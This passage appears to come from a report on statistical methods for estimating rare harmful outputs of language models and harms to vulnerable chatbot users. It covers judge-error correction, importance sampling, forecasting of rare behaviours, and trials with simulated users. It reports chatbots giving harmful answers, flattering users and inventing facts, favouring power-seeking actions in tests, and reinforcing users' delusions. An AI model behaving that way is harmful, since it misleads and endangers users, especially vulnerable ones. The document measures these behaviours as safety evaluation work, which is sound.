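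But rare harms also make it harder to know how precise the estimate is. The confidence intervals in Wu and colleagues rely on an approximation that improves as the sample grows but is likely to be poor when the estimate depends on two or three harmful answers with large weights. A simple guarantee that holds for any sample size would be useless in practice, because with 1,200 answers it would give an interval wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%. Ordinary intervals also assume a fixed number of tests, which is a problem if the evaluator stops as soon as the interval looks narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

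### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Weighting corrects for selection but not for labelling errors. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 10% of outputs are harmful, 99% of the flagged outputs will be harmful, but if only 0.05% are harmful, that share falls to about 31%. In one million outputs at the lower rate, the judge would flag 450 of the 500 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones.

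The same judge therefore distorts the flagged and unflagged rates by very different amounts, as the table shows for model A.

| Part of the target population | True rate | Rate according to the judge | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4% | 3.7% | 97% |
| Unflagged | 0.02% | 0.118% | 15% |
| Whole population | 0.219% | 0.297% | 66% |

The judge overstates the rate of harm nearly sixfold on unflagged prompts, but an evaluator who checks it only on flagged prompts would conclude that it is very reliable.

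If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the correction is simple. Let *t* be the true rate, *j* the rate according to the judge, *s* the sensitivity and *e* the false-alarm rate. The judge's alarms consist of the harmful outputs it catches and the harmless ones it gets wrong, so *j* = *st* + *e*(1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*j* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

For model A this is (0.297% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or 0.219%. The formula, called the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about *s* and *e*. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *e* is small, that is, when the judge is little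 better than chance.

For rare harms, the correction can be unstable even with a good judge, because it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate *e*. Suppose people check 5,000 harmless answers and find that the judge raised five false alarms. The 95% interval for *e* is about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the corrected rate for model A could be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.29%. Errors in the sensitivity *s* matter far less. If *s* were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 0.219% to about 0.246%.

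Pinterest publishes uncorrected rates by default and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For model A, the false-alarm rate would be a third of the measured rate. When a rate rises suddenly, the company has experts review the alarms that affect the estimate most before it accepts the rise as real.

An evaluator could also have people read every answer that raises an alarm. With 10,000 tests of model A split in the best way, the judge would raise about 156 alarms on flagged prompts and seven on unflagged ones. About six of those seven would be false alarms, which would inflate the estimate by roughly 950 harmful outputs per million prompts. Reading just those seven answers would therefore remove nearly all the error that false alarms cause. The evaluator would still have to divide the result by the judge's sensitivity to account for the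 harmful outputs it missed.

Estimating the judge's sensitivity requires many answers that really are harmful, and flagged prompts are the obvious place to find them. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the answers used to check the judge contain a different share of positives from the test. This is true only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Dobi and colleagues warn that riskier content may also be harder to judge, so they estimate the error rates on a random part of the same weighted sample. This works well for false alarms but less well for sensitivity on unflagged prompts, because a sample of 10,000 tests would contain only about one harmful answer from which to estimate it.

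A judge's error rates can also differ between models. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a model that produces confused answers when attacked, which a judge may wrongly label harmful. Suppose another model has the same true rates as model A, but the judge wrongly labels 0.3% of its harmless answers as harmful, compared with 0.1% for model A. On flagged prompts, the measured rates would be nearly the same, at 3.7% for model A and 3.9% for the other model. Across all traffic, they would be 0.30% and 0.50%, so the other model would look two-thirds more harmful. Evaluators who compare rare harms therefore need to check the judge separately on each model.

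A judge with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored customers' conversations with AI agents and recognised only about a fifth of the patterns of error. In one set of conversations the judge reported no defects at all, and the correction cannot produce a useful estimate from zero. The 3/*n* bound must also be divided by the sensitivity to allow for missed harm. If a judge with a sensitivity of 20% finds no harm in 28,500 unflagged prompts, their contribution to the overall rate could still be 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.01. The developer would need 142,500 tests with no alarms to reach the original target.

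## How are harmful outputs measured when they are too rare for ordinary sampling?

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million, and an evaluator would need about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%. Williams and colleagues use this example to describe a limit of their simulations of ChatGPT traffic. They calculated that about 700,000 conversations would reliably reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 replies, which is nearly 300 times the rate of the one-in-ten-million failure. This assumes that their audit would notice any misbehaviour that appeared ten times.

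Such rare failures still matter for a popular chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one reply in ten million were harmful, ChatGPT would give over 250 harmful replies a day.

### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A harmful output can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the model seldom gives it even in response to those prompts. An evaluator calculates the overall rate by multiplying each prompt's share of traffic by its chance of a harmful answer and adding the results. Both cases can therefore produce the same overall rate, such as one in ten million.

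| Risky prompts as a share of traffic | Chance of a harmful answer to each risky prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All prompts | 1 in 10 million |

If one prompt in ten million always causes harm, the evaluator has to find that prompt, but a single answer to it is enough. If every prompt carries the same tiny risk, selecting prompts doesn't help. If only some prompts are risky and each rarely causes harm, the evaluator needs to find those prompts and sample many answers to each. For example, if about one in 10,000 answers to the risky prompts is harmful, one million answers would include about 100 harmful ones.

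### Searching for rare prompts

Some current research on this problem goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) to very small language models and estimated how often a particular token would come out. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same input always gave the same output, and an output was rare only because few inputs produced it. The tokens studied were harmless and appeared for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, while each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs.

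The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs more often where the target token seemed likely, then weighted each result by the input's original probability divided by its probability under the new sampling distribution. Weighting flagged prompts by their inclusion probabilities follows the same principle. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling can turn any red-teaming method into a way to estimate a rate, if the evaluator can calculate these ratios. Wu and Hilton could calculate them because they had built the input distributions themselves, but there is no formula for the probability of each prompt in real traffic.

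Importance sampling over inputs also depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it often finds none for the rarest tokens and then gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

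Both papers therefore also test ways of extrapolating from a model's internal activity without finding a triggering input. In Wu and Hilton's tests, extrapolation was more accurate than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that the best extrapolation method depends on whether underestimates are worse than overestimates.

### Sampling from a more harmful version of the model

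In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues study rare outputs instead, estimating how often a model would answer a given prompt harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once by always choosing the most likely next token (a *greedy* answer) and then 10,000 times with random sampling. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

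| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to about five of the 313 requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to about 232 of them (74%). A single harmful answer is enough to count a request, so the 74% would rise with more samples and does not measure how often the model's answers are harmful.

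Generating 10,000 answers to each request takes over three million answers per model. To reduce this, Angell and colleagues sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and use weights to recover the original model's rate. If the modified version gives *k* answers *x*₁, …, *xₖ* to a prompt, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

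Here *h* is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not, *p* is the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer, and *q* is the probability that the modified version would.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times and the modified version does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the modified version, so each gets a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the modified version, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

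The estimate is unbiased only if the modified model can give every harmful answer that the original could. This *support condition* corresponds to the rule that every prompt must have an inclusion probability above zero. Angell and colleagues can satisfy it by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into each choice of token. But even then, very large weights can still distort the estimate. If the original supplies half the mixture at every step, the weight of a 100-token answer is capped only at 2¹⁰⁰.

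### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 weighted answers generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading questions. It helped most when the behaviour was rare.

The check is weakest for the rarest harms. If a request's true probability of producing a harmful answer is one in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary answers will contain no harmful ones about 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, so the comparison selects requests by their sampling results. Every remaining request has an ordinary estimate of at least one in 10,000, so a request with a true probability of one in 100,000 can remain only if its ordinary estimate is at least ten times too high. A correct weighted estimate would then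 look too low.

Liu, Didier and colleagues reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B and got worse results. With 1,024 answers per run and five runs, the earlier method's average estimates for three topics were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Their own method's were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. Their method samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through the answers, copies partial answers that seem likely to become harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights each time to keep the estimate unbiased.

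But harmful answers weren't very rare in this test, with rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of answers would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method could have improved on it much. On two of the three topics, the modified version also gave harmful answers less often than the original, which suggests the rerun didn't reproduce the method well.

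They also tested a rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story by a very small model, which occurred about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version of their own method matched ordinary sampling that used about twice as many samples. Judging by the spread of its estimates, the method of Angell and colleagues did worse than ordinary sampling. The 10- to 20-fold saving may therefore depend heavily on how well the modified version suits the model and the harm.

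The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders usually can't use it on commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An evaluator may know how likely each tested prompt is to produce a harmful output, but want to estimate the risk from the far larger number of prompts that will arrive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small sample. If the highest probability is greater among 1,000 prompts than among 100, it is probably greater still among 100,000, and evaluators may be able to estimate by how much from the trend.

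The method relies on extreme value theory. Just as the average of many random draws tends towards a bell curve, the largest of many draws tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability of harm *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family. The share of prompts that score above a high value *ψ* then falls exponentially:

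log(share above *ψ*) = *b* − *aψ*.

For the riskiest of *n* prompts, that share is about 1/*n*. Substituting this and solving for the score gives

*ψ* = (log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore adds a fixed amount to the score and so multiplies −log *p* by a fixed factor. Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest, which marks the top 1%, has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. With base-10 logarithms, −log *p* falls from 6 to 5 as *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, so each further tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by 5/6.

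| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* | Chance of harm for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | about 1 in 800 |

Small differences in the sample change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a one in 50,000 chance instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about four times as high. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

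Small risks also add up across prompts, so the riskiest prompt isn't the only concern. If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the sample, while the baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

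The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (about 50-fold), compared with 2.4 (about 250-fold) for the baseline. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so given the average error, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

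For total risk, the average errors were 1.3 powers of ten with the method and 2.5 with the baseline.

These tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the riskiest prompt's probability were typically correct to within a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities in this test were much higher. With 500 answers per prompt, ordinary sampling will usually miss an output that has a probability of one in 10,000. Weighted sampling like that of Angell and colleagues could estimate such low probabilities.

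Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives an average error of 0.05 for forecasts of the highest probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller when no tested prompt had made the model favour the bad action, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 0.14 and 0.18.

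### Judging very rare harms

False alarms matter most when harm is rare, and they could explain part of the rise that Angell and colleagues found with repeated sampling. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B drew any flagged answer, so if the judge made such mistakes equally often for all five models, false alarms could account for at most that share of requests to each model. Most of the 74% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B that drew a flagged answer would then remain unexplained, but a judge's error rate can differ between models.

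Weighted sampling can also magnify a false alarm. In the example with 500 answers, harmless answers are about half as common in the modified version as in the original, so each gets a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true probability of 0.01%. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would make at least one such error in about 22% of these runs.

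The definition of harm can also change, and samples collected under the old definition may then underestimate the new rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate for one prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused old samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the estimate rose only from 4.5 to 12.1, because the sampling had focused on stories that were toxic under the old definition and rarely produced the newly included ones. Three of the four versions of Liu, Didier and colleagues' own method gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate.

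### Rewording and new kinds of prompts

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold when the prompt is slightly reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ordinary ways each. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about five in a trillion for the original to 1.5 in a thousand for the rewrite with the highest probability.

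The worst of 25 estimates tends to look worse than it is, partly because of chance (the winner's curse), so fresh answers were drawn for 100 of the requests. With 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites, so the winner's curse does not explain most of the difference.

They also used the estimates from 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they seem to have split the rewrites at random rather than by request. If so, the 30% would have included about seven or eight of each request's 25 rewrites, which makes the test easier than forecasting for new requests.

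Jones and colleagues also drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. Their tests forecast for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they sampled, while forecasting for a billion prompts from a sample of 1,000 means a millionfold increase.

Extrapolation can fail even when the source of prompts stays the same. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model answer harmfully. A sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, and the ten highest scores among the other prompts don't reflect this risk. In the earlier example, the evaluator would forecast a one in 3,000 chance of harm for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 100,000 contains the phrase and always causes harm.

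### Applying the methods to real traffic

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations of ChatGPT traffic could sample more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the oversampling, but they didn't try this. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is risky, risky prompts get a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and a classifier flags 1% of traffic, including all the risky prompts. One million answers to flagged prompts would contain about ten harmful ones, a rate of one in 100,000. Multiplying that rate by the flagged share of 1% gives the correct overall rate of one in ten million, with a standard error of about a third of the estimate.

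However, the evaluator wouldn't know whether the classifier had caught every risky prompt. By the 3/*n* bound, showing that the unflagged rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million answers, all of them harmless. Williams and colleagues add that tilted sampling would miss new risks if old conversations don't let a new model use its new abilities.

Later research has moved towards measuring rare prompts and rare outputs together. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that most jailbreak research tests whether an attack can succeed rather than how likely success is among realistic users. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) still estimates the risk for one fixed prompt at a time, but *PosteriorBench* (2026) describes sampling a simulated user's prompts together with the model's responses. The simulated user is a language model, so an evaluator can calculate the probability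 of each prompt and use it to weight the samples. The resulting rate applies to simulated users, and the evaluator would still have to show that real users write similar prompts.

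## Does testing with vulnerable users reveal harms that a general sample misses?

Suppose a companion chatbot raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations in 95% of its users and lowers it by 0.95 in the other 5%. The average effect is zero, so a trial that compares average well-being with and without the chatbot would miss the harm, however many people it enrolled. Scores would vary slightly more among the chatbot users, but detecting that would take about 15,000 people per arm. If researchers could identify the harmed 5% in advance, a trial of only those people would need about 18 per arm.

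Real harms may be concentrated in even fewer users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including no one with these signs. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened any of these crises.

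Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that people with mental health conditions are likely to be at greater risk from chatbots. They describe a loop in which an agreeable chatbot strengthens a user's belief, the user returns with the stronger belief, and the chatbot adapts to it. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs from little evidence, and isolated people have fewer friends to contradict them.

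If this account is right, vulnerability predicts who will be harmed, not just who will end a study in a worse state because they started in one. Showing this requires an interaction test, which few studies have run.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues looked for emotional conversations among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users" and kept them there. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users. Automated classifiers labelled conversations for cues such as affection or requests for support.

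Power users showed every cue more often than the random sample, and some cues more than twice as often. But heavy use was only a rough predictor. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed a typical cue never or in less than 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues also tracked power users over several weeks and found that a small minority showed more cues over time. They say they can't tell whether the model or events in these people's lives caused the increase.

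The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They did not select people for vulnerability. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished, so anyone who left because the chatbot upset them is missing from the results.

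Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The changes in dependence and socialising were statistically significant among the heaviest users. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose month went badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't rule this out. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared without one.

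Loneliness at the start of the study strongly predicted loneliness at the end. On a four-point scale, a participant who began one point lonelier than another ended about 0.88 points lonelier. Because this is below 1, the loneliest participants moved slightly towards the average, which Fang and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. A trial that enrolled only lonely people and compared their scores before and after would therefore tend to show an improvement even if the chatbot did nothing. The same doubt applies to *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study that compared symptoms before and after use and predicted larger improvements for people who started with worse symptoms.

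Researchers can use this relationship without selecting lonely people. If the correlation between first and last scores is close to 0.88, adjusting for the first score removes about 77% (0.88²) of the variance in last scores. A trial then needs less than a quarter as many people to detect the same average effect.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether users' initial traits changed the effects of voice and topic. People who were highly dependent on the chatbot early on ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text, the opposite of what one would expect if an engaging voice made vulnerable users more dependent. However, the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the assigned chatbot could already have affected it.

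Their measure of socialising doesn't have this problem, because they took it before the trial began. Among people who already socialised little, personal conversations reduced socialising further compared with free choice (*p* = 0.02). This hints that vulnerability predicts the effect, but the effect was small, and one such result among about 16 similar comparisons could easily be due to chance.

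Dohnány and colleagues write that the most isolated participants drove the negative outcomes in these two studies. The studies support a weaker claim. Heavier users had worse outcomes, and participants who were lonelier at the start tended to be lonelier at the end, but the studies don't show that heavy use harmed isolated people more than others.

### Young adults at risk of psychosis

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and kept 952 after quality checks. They used a 21-item questionnaire on early symptoms of psychosis and the distress these cause. They classed the 28% of the sample with a distress score of 20 or more as being at elevated risk. A score that high is a reason for a clinical assessment, but it is not a diagnosis.

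People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among people who had tried it, 22% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk users were also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations a day, although their sessions were not clearly longer. Between 13% and 31% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each of the survey's statements about delusion-like experiences with AI.

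A survey taken at a single moment can't show why frequent chatbot use and symptoms go together. Frequent use might worsen symptoms, people with symptoms might seek out chatbots, or something else, such as isolation or poor sleep, might cause both.

The survey does show how well heavy use would work as a way of finding people at risk.

| Chatbot use | Elevated risk | Low risk | Share at elevated risk |
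|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 53 | 60 | 47% |
| Less often | 188 | 544 | 26% |
| All users | 241 | 604 | 29% |

If researchers recruited only people who used chatbots several times a day, the share of participants at elevated risk would rise from 29% to 47%, but they would miss 78% of the people at risk (188 of 241). These figures come from volunteers on a paid survey site, so they may not hold for young adults in general.

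Following people over time at least shows which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, so the researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63%. Participants also chose how much to use companions, so other differences between heavier and lighter users could explain the result.

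### A companion-chatbot trial that found no difference

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

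They also tested whether vulnerable people reported a greater impact on their social lives. On the first day, they had measured each person's mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. A clustering algorithm used these five scores to sort the 78 chatbot users into a vulnerable group of 31 and a non-vulnerable group of 47. The vulnerable group did not report a greater impact (*p* = 0.40).

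The vulnerable group made up 40% of an ordinary online sample. As a group they scored worse than average on all five measures, but most were probably far from a crisis. If 1% of users were at serious risk, a group of 78 people would have only about a 54% chance of including at least one of them.

The groups were also small, with 31 and 47 people. The standard error on the difference between them was about 0.23 standard deviations, so the comparison had 80% power only if the true gap was at least about 0.65 standard deviations. If the true gap was 0.3, power was about 25%, and the researchers would have needed about 360 chatbot users to raise it to 80%.

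The outcome measure could also have hidden a difference between the groups. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social interactions and relationships, from 1 to 7. Guingrich and Graziano then used each rating's distance from the neutral midpoint, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" both counted as 3. If the chatbot had harmed the vulnerable group as much as it helped the others, this test would have shown no difference. The ratings also depend on people noticing how a chatbot affects them.

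A more direct test would compare changes in loneliness between Replika users and word-game players within each group. If the word-game players split into groups of similar sizes, the trial could reliably have detected a difference in effects only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

People who began the study wanting company or someone to talk to tended to see the chatbot as more human, and they reported a larger effect on their social lives. Loneliness on the first day did not predict how human the chatbot seemed (correlation 0.03, compared with 0.40 for wanting company). Recruiting by loneliness score might therefore select the wrong people. But those who saw the chatbot as more human mostly rated its effects more favourably, so recruiting people who want company could reveal larger effects without revealing more harm.

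### A representative sample

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,302 people to represent the UK population, rather than selecting vulnerable users. Each person had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed health, careers or relationships, with different instructions to the model, and a ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no different from that of the hobby group.

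This result is informative about the average person but doesn't rule out harm concentrated in a minority of people. If the nine groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect an average difference of about 0.19 standard deviations between the advice groups and the hobby group. If advice lowered some people's well-being by a full standard deviation without affecting the others, it would have to harm 19% of recipients to cause a difference that large.

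The trial also removed some of the most likely causes of harm, because a classifier checked every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. Without it, 22 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Even if each of them had lost one standard deviation of well-being, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations.

Counting the people who get clearly worse is better suited to detecting concentrated harm than taking an average, and Luettgau and colleagues included this among their questions. But this also requires a large sample. If 5% of the hobby group deteriorated anyway, the rate in the advice groups would have to be about 9% for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Luettgau and colleagues chose not to study intensive use or people in crisis, partly for ethical reasons. If the 0.07% figure for ChatGPT users applied to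 their participants, one or two of them would have been in acute crisis.

A representative sample also includes people who would never seek emotional support from a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they wanted to talk to a person or an AI, and some then got the partner they hadn't chosen. Support from an AI was better only for those who had chosen it. A trial that assigns chatbots to everyone could therefore misstate the effect on people who use them by choice. However, after the conversations the researchers excluded 105 people from the human condition for technical problems or short chats, but only 46 from the AI condition, which weakens the comparison between the two.

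### Simulated users

An evaluator can study how chatbots treat people in crisis by having a language model play the users instead of involving real people. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan, to make 30 user profiles. The language model played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

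The simulated users had instructions to stay in character while trying to make the chatbot fail. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that it had succeeded in making the chatbot fail. A second language model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Concern was highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Concern scores were significantly lower for simulated healthy adults with the same six aims. A judge may reasonably rate the same agreeable reply as harmless for a healthy user and dangerous for one with psychosis, so some of this gap may reflect the judge's standards rather than different replies.

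But the researchers also showed that the users' messages change what chatbots do. They took the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation, rewrote the user's message before it to be calmer, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning than fresh replies to the original message, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

The gap between chatbots also depended on the user's profile. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other models with obsessive-compulsive users, but far worse than them with manic users. A test with only obsessive-compulsive profiles would therefore miss most of the difference that appears with manic profiles.

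The average score therefore depends largely on the mix of profiles. Suppose model X scores 6 with psychotic and manic users and 2 with the other three types, while model Y scores 3.5 with all five. With equal weights, X averages 3.6 and looks slightly worse than Y. If the evaluator had left out mania, X would have averaged 3.0 and looked better than Y. Neither average represents real users, because most of them have none of these conditions and the five types aren't equally common.

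Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every real case. The term is fair for the kinds of failure they found, since a wider set of profiles would add to them. But the University of Oxford states that the findings are not estimates of how often concerning interactions occur in ordinary use.

The simulations were reasonably lifelike. Clinicians rated 488 exchanges and called only 1% clearly artificial. They agreed moderately with the automated judge (a correlation of 0.49), slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.41). But clinicians can confirm only that a conversation looks plausible, not that real patients would say these things as often or keep talking for as long.

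OpenAI also uses simulated users who try to make its models fail. In these tests, the share of unacceptable replies in conversations about emotional reliance rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate such discrepancies.

The drop was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. The simulated users may also press harder than real ones, or real traffic may contain too few such conversations for the change to show. If one reply in 1,000 came from a conversation like those in the test, a real change of this size would raise the overall rate by only about 3 per 100,000 replies. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 320,000 random replies from each model. OpenAI's card doesn't say how large the online test was, so readers can't tell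 how much reassurance it offers.

Even a perfect simulation of users' messages would not show how a conversation affects the users. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, notes that two people can write similar messages in very different mental states, and that some of the highest-risk patients say the least. Morrin recommends measuring people directly after a conversation and then following up on their sleep and behaviour. People could be asked, for example, how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue. Harmful exchanges can also run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks, while the Oxford-led audit used ten turns.

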